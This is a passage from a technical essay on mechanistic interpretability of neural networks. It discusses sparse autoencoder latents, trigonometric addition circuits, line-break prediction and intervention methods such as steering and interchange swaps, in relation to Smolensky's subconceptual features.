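as small as possible on average. The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the latents' activations, so it favours solutions that use few of them, and λ sets how much this matters. The columns of W_d always have length one. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long. A common alternative, the Top-K autoencoder, has no penalty but allows at most k latents to be active at once.

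The penalty is necessary because, with more latents than dimensions, many combinations of strengths give the same vector. In the 120-degree example, equal amounts of all three directions cancel, so strengths of 1, 1 and 0 produce the same vector as strengths of 2, 2 and 1. The penalty is smaller for the first set, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 5.

However, that vector also has length one, so a single latent pointing in its direction could reconstruct it with an activation of 1, giving an even lower sparsity penalty. If features 1 and 2 often occur together and the dictionary has a latent to spare, training favors using it for the combination, even if the network itself represents the two features separately.

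### From 512 units to large language models

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units. They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. They concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

One of the 4,096 latents responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single unit responded so specifically to Arabic. The latent's direction gave substantial weight to 27 units, and the unit with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. Removing the latent's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder was trained only on activation vectors, without information about the network's predictions, so this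 drop in performance is good evidence that the network uses the direction.

Bricken and colleagues had chosen this latent partly because it was easy to check. For a broader test, they had the language model Claude describe individual latents and units, then judge from each description which tokens that latent or unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for units, where guessing would give 50%. Replacing the layer's activations with the rebuilt vectors kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

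Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Adly Templeton and others found interpretable features that connect text with images. Even in large models, a sum of separate latents, like the DISCOVER equation, still has no term for properties that depend on coffee and cup together, unless a latent represents the combination.

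In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for such missing terms in OpenLLaMA-3B by training a 50,000-latent autoencoder together with a second component that used the active latents to improve the rebuilt vectors. This component had a linear part and a part for interactions between latents. The linear part alone reduced the error that the rebuilt vectors caused in the model's predictions by 50.9%, and both parts together reduced it by 51.9%. The interactions therefore added little to the linear part, although a different design might find more.

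### Narrower and finer

The one-layer model has latents for Australia, Canada, DNA sequences and French. These are ordinary concepts, and their number partly depends on how researchers judge the method. Bricken and colleagues compared autoencoders partly by whether their latents seemed interpretable. In an earlier test, the word intrusion task, people see several words that score highly on one dimension and one that doesn't, and try to pick the odd one out. Klindt and colleagues report that people succeeded 57% of the time with ordinary word embeddings and 71% with sparse versions made by Faruqui and others in 2015. A feature that people can't recognize fails such tests, so researchers who rely on them will tend to prefer dictionaries full of familiar concepts.

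Other latents are less familiar. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, and one for "the" in machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". People writing about mathematics presumably don't think of "the" as a different word there than elsewhere, so these latents are finer than the concepts people consciously use when writing.

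A latent for "the" in mathematical text is finer than a word because it covers only some uses of that word, whereas a rounded vowel is an ingredient that many words share. Smolensky meant his features to be shared ingredients, because these let a network treat new combinations sensibly. Having a separate latent for each kind of "the" provides less of this benefit, although Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar roles have similar directions, so they share part of their patterns.

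These latents may partly be a product of the penalty, because using one latent for mathematical "the" incurs a smaller penalty than using separate latents for "the" and mathematics. Bricken and colleagues accept this possibility but think the network probably does treat some of the combinations as units. If the network represented "the" and mathematics separately, it could only add the tendency to predict words that follow "the" to the tendency to predict mathematical words. A combined feature allows sharper predictions.

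### What a label can hide

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for it, which seems to respond to every token in such a string. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents respond to such strings, and "base64" would be a fair label for any of them.

Bricken and colleagues found that one of the three mostly responds to letters and another to digits. The latent for digits makes another digit much less likely to come next. This makes sense because the model's vocabulary groups consecutive digits into one token, so a non-digit usually follows a single-digit token. Someone reading the string character by character would have no reason to make this distinction.

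The third latent seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to respond to strings that decode to ordinary text. Most programmers would recognize base64 but couldn't tell at a glance whether a string encodes text. The label was correct but missed a distinction the model made that people had overlooked. Still, each of these latents responds to a narrower type of base64 that we can describe in words once we know what to look for.

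In other cases the label itself is slightly wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, analysed 36 autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that responded to at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for b, for example, also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 out of 1 on tokens set aside for testing, but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

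Zhang and colleagues concluded that the autoencoders had learned something like "the letter near the start". This is much closer to what Smolensky meant, because it resembles the familiar category but applies to more tokens. As with Rosenberg's front vowels, the familiar name fits well enough that a researcher could easily accept it without looking further. But the choice of 70% affects which latent represents a letter, so the 5% figure depends partly on the test.

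### Concepts that need several latents

Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as the set of its examples and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. In an autoencoder with a ReLU and no limit on the number of active latents, each latent's set lies on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. A single latent can therefore represent a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's examples from everything else.

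When one cluster of points on a page is surrounded by others, no single straight line can separate it from them, but several lines together can enclose it. In a test with artificial data of this kind, the best single latent had an F1 score of 0.405 for the middle cluster. F1 falls when a latent misses examples or includes wrong ones. Requiring seven latents to be active at once raised the score to 0.887.

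The same effect appears with photographs. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the best single latent scored 0.446 and a combination of five scored 0.768. Each of the five also responds to things other than tench, but only tench tend to activate all of them. This resembles Smolensky's (8b), in which a pattern over elements represents a concept that no single element stands for.

But whether a concept needs several latents depends on the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts, made up of ten kinds of image and five review ratings. With ReLU autoencoders, a combination of latents worked best for 13 of them. When the comparison also included Top-K autoencoders, a single latent worked best for 12. They also found that a combination can compensate for a badly placed latent, even when one well-placed latent would be enough. So these results don't show that the image model itself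 builds "tench" from five pieces.

### Splitting and absorption

The base64 latents are an example of feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary gives way to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In terms of sets, a latent θ splits into θ₁, θ₂ and so on if

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ …

and the narrower sets barely overlap. On this definition, a larger dictionary should simply show more detail, as a larger map does. Bricken and colleagues found something messier. In technical writing, latents from one dictionary often both split and merged on the way to the next, so the result wasn't a tree.

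Feature absorption is a further complication. David Chanin and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption*, using the first letters of words. A latent for "s" should respond to every token that starts with "st", since those tokens also start with "s". Absorption occurs when it fails to respond to some of them and a more specific latent responds instead.

The penalty encourages this gap. Suppose "starts with s" and "starts with st" have directions at right angles, and both features have strength 1 in the vector for "stone". Rebuilding the vector with one latent for each feature gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along the sum rebuilds the vector equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, if the "s" latent is inactive. Someone who relied on the "s" latent to find words starting with "s" would then miss "stone".

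Zhang and colleagues examined one Top-K autoencoder in which the "s" latent missed 682 tokens. A latent for the fragment "st" responded to 306 of these, but it also responded to "estanding", which doesn't start with "s", so it was not a narrower version of the "s" latent. For 99.99% of absorbing latents, the set of tokens they responded to neither contained nor was contained in the set for the latent they replaced, and about half of the tokens they responded to didn't start with the letter. Absorption here is a partial overlap between two sets, rather than a specific feature taking over part of a general one, as the name suggests.

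They then looked at 58,104 pairs of concepts in which one lies entirely inside the other. Their latents kept this relation in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both concepts had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent lay inside the other. For instance, tokens starting with "tw" fell under the latent for "w" instead of the one for "t". Similarly, the latents for days of the week mostly fell outside the latent for "time".

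### Taking latents apart

A larger dictionary produces narrower latents, but researchers can also break down the latents they already have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each direction in the first one's dictionary from a few elements in its own dictionary. A latent for Einstein broke down into elements such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

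These elements are ingredients in Smolensky's sense, because many people are scientists and many things are German. But they are also ordinary concepts, like the features in Hinton's family-tree network. Decomposing a latent doesn't make its pieces subconceptual, though the method might find stranger ingredients elsewhere.

Leask and colleagues concluded that autoencoders don't find a unique and complete list of basic features. Small dictionaries lack information that larger ones have, and the latents of larger ones are often combinations of features. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a network has an ideal set of "true features", which dictionaries of different sizes show "at resolutions of different granularity". But they recognized that there may be no correct number of features. For example, if a feature varies continuously over several dimensions, a larger dictionary can always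 divide it further.

The evidence favours a range of resolutions over one intermediate level. The resolution depends on the penalty or limit on active latents as well as the size of the dictionary. As Zhang and colleagues allowed more latents to be active at once, the probability that a general latent responded along with a more specific one rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At first the specific latent took over some of the general latent's cases. Then its cases fell within the general latent's, and finally the general latent became so broad that it covered unrelated things. Finer resolutions don't simply subdivide coarser ones, because latents merge and overlap as well as divide.

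The best resolution depends on what we want to explain. One base64 latent is enough to explain why the model continues a string with more base64, but we need the separate latent for digits to explain why it avoids a second digit. Neither dictionary gives the exact account that Smolensky expected at the subconceptual level, since even 131,072 latents lost 5.5% of the layer's contribution to prediction. In his models, the units had fine-grained meanings and obeyed exact equations. In the one-layer transformer, the units still obey exact equations, but most of the meanings we can recognize belong to the latents, which describe the network only approximately.

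## Which computations have been explained by variables below the concepts?

The clearest explanations so far are of small numerical tasks, such as adding numbers, working out the day of the week and judging when a line of text is full. In these cases researchers found variables that people don't consciously use for the task, and traced at least part of the calculation that turns them into an answer. This explains more than finding a latent for base64 digits does, because it also shows how the network uses its variables.

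### Adding on a clock

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, as the hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add the numbers from 0 to 112 with a limit of 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number had its own input, and the inputs didn't encode the order of the numbers. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorized them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

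A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead turned each number into sines and cosines, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. We can follow the method on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 5 and 9, we first look up their angles:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |

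The product rules of trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = (−0.866)(0) − (0.5)(−1) = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (0.5)(0) + (−0.866)(−1) = 0.866

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The calculation has no step that checks whether the total has passed 12, because a full turn returns to the same point.

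The network scores each candidate answer c by computing cos(a + b − c), which is the sum of the two results above weighted by cos c and sin c. The score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × 0.866 = 1, the highest possible. The score for 3 is 0.866, and the score for 8, on the opposite side of the clock, is −1.

On a single clock with 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, too close to tell apart reliably. The network used five circles at once to separate them. Adding 1 to the number moves the point 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions around, depending on the circle. The neighbour scores 0.71 on the first circle and −0.97 on the last. When the scores from all five are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbour about −2.

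Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its answer scores made the loss much higher, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. Replacing these units' activations with values from simple sine and cosine formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. Ten directions in the hidden layer, one cosine and one sine for each frequency, carried the result to the output, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

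This is close to a complete explanation of a trained network. The variables are also shared ingredients in Smolensky's sense, because many numbers have similar cosines on any one circle and only the combination of circles identifies a number. People who have studied trigonometry know what sines are, but they don't use them to add.

### The right variables depend on the task

Networks don't always solve modular addition this way. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric rules in a very different kind of network, an image generator that does modular addition with pictures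 of numbers.

The method also doesn't transfer directly to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this use of sines and cosines as elegant but specific to modular addition. When researchers analysed modular multiplication with the same waves, they found that the networks used all the frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used the wrong waves. Reordering the numbers turns multiplication into addition, and the analysis then shows the networks using only a few frequencies.

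Multiplication modulo 7 illustrates the reordering. If we start at 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7, we get 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. We can place these six numbers in this order on a clock, at positions 0 to 5. To multiply 6 by 5, we add their positions, 3 and 5, to get 8, which is position 2 on a six-hour clock. The number there is 2, which is the remainder when 30 is divided by 7.

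The variables were simple, but researchers had been looking for different ones, as they had in Othello-GPT when they looked for "black" instead of "mine". In modular multiplication, the better variables come from number theory, and few people would think of them while multiplying.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models learn to add from general text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles and a line. Positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so 27 and 37 have the same position on the first three circles and differ only on the last circle and the line. They call this shape a helix. Describing a position on it takes nine numbers, two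 for each circle and one for the line.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number, for example 40 + 15 instead of 27 + 15. They then replaced its internal vector for 40 with a vector for 27 computed from the helix, and measured how much the score for 42 rose. For comparison, they also tried the model's own vector for 27, the part of that vector lying along the nine directions in which the number vectors vary most, and a smooth curve with no repetition:

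| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the model's own vector for addition and 95% for subtraction, but only 66% for multiplication by 1.5. In the last two rows the nine main directions do better, so the helix must leave out something in the vectors that is useful for those tasks. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the equation is not so flexible that it would fit anything.

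Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, bring the two helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the model's units were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the most important units with values calculated from repeating waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

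"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the model combines the two helices with the product rules, as the small network does on its circles. The paper gives good evidence for the inputs and outputs of this calculation but could not isolate the combining step, so its account of that step is a plausible guess.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual units and reached a different conclusion. They found that a subset of components, with the rest held at their average values, accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance on the four basic arithmetic operations. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the answers. Many of these units responded to simple patterns. For example, one was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the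 scores of answers in that range.

Solving a problem takes several patterns of this kind. For 226 − 68, the unit just described boosts every answer from 150 to 180. If a second unit boosts answers that end in 8, the two together boost 158, 168 and 178 the most, and further units can separate these. Nikankin and colleagues called such a collection a "bag of heuristics", because no single rule does the whole calculation.

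The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to at least one heuristic. Disabling all the units for one heuristic reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 units per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The 91% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers drew up the list of heuristics by looking at the units' activity, and an overlap of little more than 60% could count as a match. They acknowledged that human preconceptions may have influenced the categories.

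Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models doesn't fully explain their disagreement. Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 implements a heuristic, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it could be reading the ten-number circle. The remaining question is whether the model first represents the sum and then reads off the answer, or whether many units push towards the answer independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's success with a helix for the sum supports the first view. But heuristics might build that helix, since nobody has isolated the step that does, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their procedure could be one of several working together.

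The two accounts also differ in how close they are to everyday concepts. People sometimes consciously use heuristics, such as noticing that an answer must be even or must lie between 150 and 180, but hardly anyone would think of the cosine of a number's angle on a five-step circle.

### Knowing when a line is full

Some texts have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict where each line ends. A person writing on a card can see the edge, but a language model receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each one contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

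One study found that a language model keeps track of the number of characters since the last line break. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a curve that winds through several dimensions, and six directions capture 95% of the variation between them. Interpretability researchers call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold. A linear probe could predict the count very well, even though the model doesn't encode it along a single direction. Ten latents from a learned dictionary cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one responds to counts between about 35 and 55 and the next to counts between 45 and 65.

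The curve is useful because the model has to compare the count with the width of the line. If both were numbers along a single direction, multiplying them would give a result that simply grows with the count, without marking the end of the line. On a circle, a rotation solves this. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees, so that a width of 50 is at 100 degrees, and an attention head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The match between them is then

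cos(100° − 2° × count − 10°),

which is 0.5 at a count of 15 and reaches its maximum of 1 at 45, with five characters left. The same rotation works for a width of 80, where the maximum is at 75.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, several attention heads transform the real curve in a similar way. Before the transformation, the vectors for a count and a matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the similarity is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The simple circle gives 0.995 at a count of 42, barely different from the maximum, so nearby counts are hard to tell apart. The extra bends in the real curve reduce this problem, as does having several heads that each rotate it by a different amount.

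Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In one example, the line had 8 characters left and "aluminum." needed 10, so the model predicted a line break, whereas "tin" would have fitted. When a place where the line should break was paired with one where it shouldn't, a boundary calculated from average vectors ranked the first higher 91% of the time.

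Gurnee and colleagues changed the count by replacing only the part of the activation vector in the six directions, and this changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed those directions, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also used their account to create an error. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in files that record changes to code they also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

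The account doesn't cover how the model estimates the line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. The researchers used only latents to explain how the model chose the next word, and found no geometric description of that choice.

Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes, but made little progress because they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the latents. The curve then gave a simpler explanation than the latents did, because one rotation replaced many separate interactions between latents for counts and latents for widths. They call the added complexity of an explanation that stops at the latents a "complexity tax".

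### Features that need more than one direction

The circles and curves in these examples don't fit the idea that every feature has one direction. But describing a point on a circle takes two numbers, which could be two separate features rather than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift it so that it splits into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, might be independent parts of a place's location. A code with a separate direction for each breed of dog is also reducible, because a dog is normally only one breed.

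A circle fails both conditions. If the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one has to be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. Both coordinates are also active at most points. Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping latents with similar directions. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in the right order.

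Intervention experiments indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with dates. Each day takes up a seventh of a turn. If Monday is at position 0, Friday is at position 4, and four days later is position 8, which is the same as position 1, Tuesday. This is modular addition again, but these models learned it from ordinary text.

The meaning of the space between two days is less clear. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, moved Llama3.1-8B's activations gradually from the average vector for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But the model may not use those in-between points when it reads normal text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether some vectors seem to fall between days because the surrounding text shifts them. To separate the two explanations,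 it takes passages ending in a weekday and swaps in each of the other days, so that each passage yields seven vectors with the same context.

### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a few latents that are active together along the whole curve, with their strengths giving the position, as two coordinates do on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The autoencoder can also use many latents that each cover a short stretch, which they call tiling. A tiled weekday circle might have one latent for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on, and someone who inspected them one by one wouldn't learn that the days form a circle.

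Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two. The autoencoders kept all the information about a curve but split it among overlapping latents, and they needed many more latents to reconstruct the curve than it has dimensions. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

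This helps explain feature splitting, since a larger dictionary can cover the same curve with shorter segments. Two training runs may also divide the curve in different places without either set of latents being wrong. Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that changing a single latent often has unreliable effects because it pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it.

They tried to regroup the fragments by finding latents that tend to be active, or inactive, at the same time. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. In their tests, grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, didn't separate the groups. Grouping by activity also found a group that nobody had been looking for, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. They regard regrouping as a workaround, because many latents respond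 to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

### Looking for subspaces from the start

Another option is to change the autoencoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduces block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dictionary into small blocks of directions and rebuild an activation vector as

h ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + …,

where each D contains the directions of one block and each z is a short list of numbers giving a position within it. Training allows only a few blocks to be active at once, but places no such limit on the numbers inside a block. With one direction per block, this is almost an ordinary sparse autoencoder. With two, a single block can contain a whole circle.

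In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave each block up to 16 dimensions, but in the vision model DINOv3 most of the 32,000 blocks effectively used between two and four. The method looks for features with several dimensions, so finding some is less informative than finding that the blocks used so few of the dimensions available to them.

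A later study of the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 found one block that contained the whole range of angles. Some of the block's directions varied with the angle like a cosine that repeats once per turn, while others repeated twice or more. A wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned upside down. This explains why some of the neurons respond to both, which researchers had noticed in 2020 but had not explained. Each neuron covers only part of a simpler description, although the neurons had looked like natural variables.

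Many of the other blocks have everyday names. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, one block covers pretzels and another covers hats. Moving within the hat block changes the angle of the brim and the shape of the crown, so the block matches a familiar concept and the positions within it are finer than that concept. A third block produces cups of coffee, with the milk pattern, spoon position and cup design all varying together. This resembles Smolensky's expectation that the pattern for coffee would include details of its container, but it is one selected example and doesn't show how the model uses those details.

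Researchers are still changing the method. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes and a new way of choosing the active ones, which reduces feature splitting. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks describe the internal geometry of robot-control models better than single directions do. These studies mainly look for variables and have not yet explained a computation step by step, as has been done for modular addition.

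### From clocks to intuition

These cases match much of what Smolensky described in 1988. The variables are continuous, each helps represent many different things, and simple arithmetic on them produces behaviour that looks like following a rule. He also wanted features that come from how networks compute instead of from an existing theory of the task, and these variables do. Circles, for example, suit a network because it can rotate them with ordinary weights.

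These studies provide less support for Smolensky's claim that only the subconceptual level allows an exact account. The rule "add the numbers and start again at 113" predicts nearly every answer the small network gives, so the conceptual description of its behaviour is nearly exact. The sines and cosines explain how the network computes those answers. The line-breaking study supports Smolensky more, because the rule "count the characters and compare the total with the width" gives no reason to expect "@@" to cause a mistake. The researchers found that mistake by using an account in terms of attention heads and curves, which does give a reason to expect it. Smolensky had made the same point about his circuit model, whose mistakes he could explain only below the level of Ohm's law.

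The successes also come from favourable tasks. Nanda and colleagues noted that their network solved one problem with a single circuit, whereas larger models have many more circuits, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Gurnee and colleagues chose a task the model does well because they expected its mechanism to be clearer. In nearly all these studies, the researchers could also list the possible values (numbers, days or character counts) in advance and plot the model's vectors against them.

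Smolensky was mainly interested in tasks where nobody can do this, such as understanding a sentence or having a hunch about a chess position. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach becomes difficult when a concept has no obvious scale. Researchers can sometimes find a scale without choosing it first, as with the latents for scientific uncertainty, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't trace how that scale affects what the model writes.

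## Are such features mechanistically real?

A feature is mechanistically real if the network uses it to produce its output, rather than merely containing a pattern that researchers can find. No single experiment can establish this, so it helps to separate four tests:

1. Information: the variable's value depends on whether the property is present.
2. Control: changing the variable changes the network's behaviour as predicted.
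3. Use: later parts of the network read the variable when they process ordinary inputs.
4. Recovery: independent analyses find the same variable.

We have already seen that a probe can detect information the network doesn't use. It is harder to distinguish a feature the network uses from one that only lets us control its output, because an intervention may affect the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

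Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also hold that part of a system represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. They add that the part must be able to misrepresent it. For example, if a network wrongly treats two different faces as the same, an error in its variable for "same face" should help explain the wrong answer. But we could also call this an accurate variable for "same face, or this particular pair". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and corrects it.

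### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers test control and use with three main kinds of intervention. Ablation removes a variable, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to find out whether the network needs it. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation vector:

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength of the push. The best-known example comes from the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, as McCoy and colleagues recount, the model became fixated on the bridge. This is good evidence of control. It is weaker evidence of use, because a strong push can produce activations that never occur when the model reads ordinary text.

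An interchange intervention avoids extreme values by taking them from another input. Researchers run the network on a base input and a source input, then give the base run the variable's value from the source run. If the variable lies along a direction d of length one, the new vector is

h′ = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) d.

The swap leaves the part of the vector orthogonal to d unchanged. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such swaps because they only set a variable to values it actually takes. However, the network may never produce the swapped value together with the rest of the vector.

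Two-digit addition is a good test case. In 27 + 64, the units digits add up to 11, so a person working on paper carries a one. The benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models have a variable for the carried one. If Llama-3.1-8B has it, we should be able to run the model on 27 + 64, replace the variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, and get 81 instead of 91.

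In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map to find this variable. Rotating the axes of the activation space wasn't enough, so they also let the map stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. Swaps along one of these dimensions then largely had the predicted effect.

The variable seemed to pass the test of control, but the researchers also tried ablation. Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model used these dimensions to carry ones, it should have got many sums wrong without them. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use them, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

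### How a swap can mislead

To find out why the swaps worked, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to points across the two dimensions. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one. Moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten, whatever the sum was. The map had linked the two directions, so that a difference in carrying shifted the answer by ten. They call such a variable a parasite feature.

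This can happen in a model with two units. Suppose the first unit has an activation of −3 for masculine subjects and 3 for feminine ones, but no outgoing connections. The second controls the verb, giving "is" when negative and "are" when positive. "The man" then has the vector (−3, −1) and "the woman" has (3, −1), and the model correctly continues both with "is".

The diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 gives a reading of −4/√2 for "the man" and 2/√2 for "the woman". Replacing the man's reading with the woman's adds (3, 3) to the vector for "the man", which gives (0, 2). The second unit is now positive, so the model switches to "are". Nothing in the model uses the gender unit, yet this result could lead us to conclude that gender controls the verb's number.

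The researchers found a parasite feature for this nonsensical rule in a real language model, Pythia-1b. They also examined a genuine rule, that plural subjects take plural verbs. Sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs, so the direction that separated the inputs matched the one that changed the output. Plotting the two directions can therefore help identify a parasite feature.

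Part of the problem is that the map was trained on its effect on the model's answers, so any combination of directions that produces the right answers scores well. McCoy and colleagues' edits are less vulnerable to this, because they fitted their equation to the network's vectors instead of its answers. Sparse autoencoders usually aren't trained on answers either, though Sutter and colleagues speculate that they could also merge unrelated directions into one latent.

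### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a sparse autoencoder's latents were simply the network's own features, the autoencoder's random starting weights should make little difference to what it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

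They paired the latents of two autoencoders so that the paired directions agreed as closely as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

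Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. Its counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign text. One training run can therefore miss a clear feature that another run finds.

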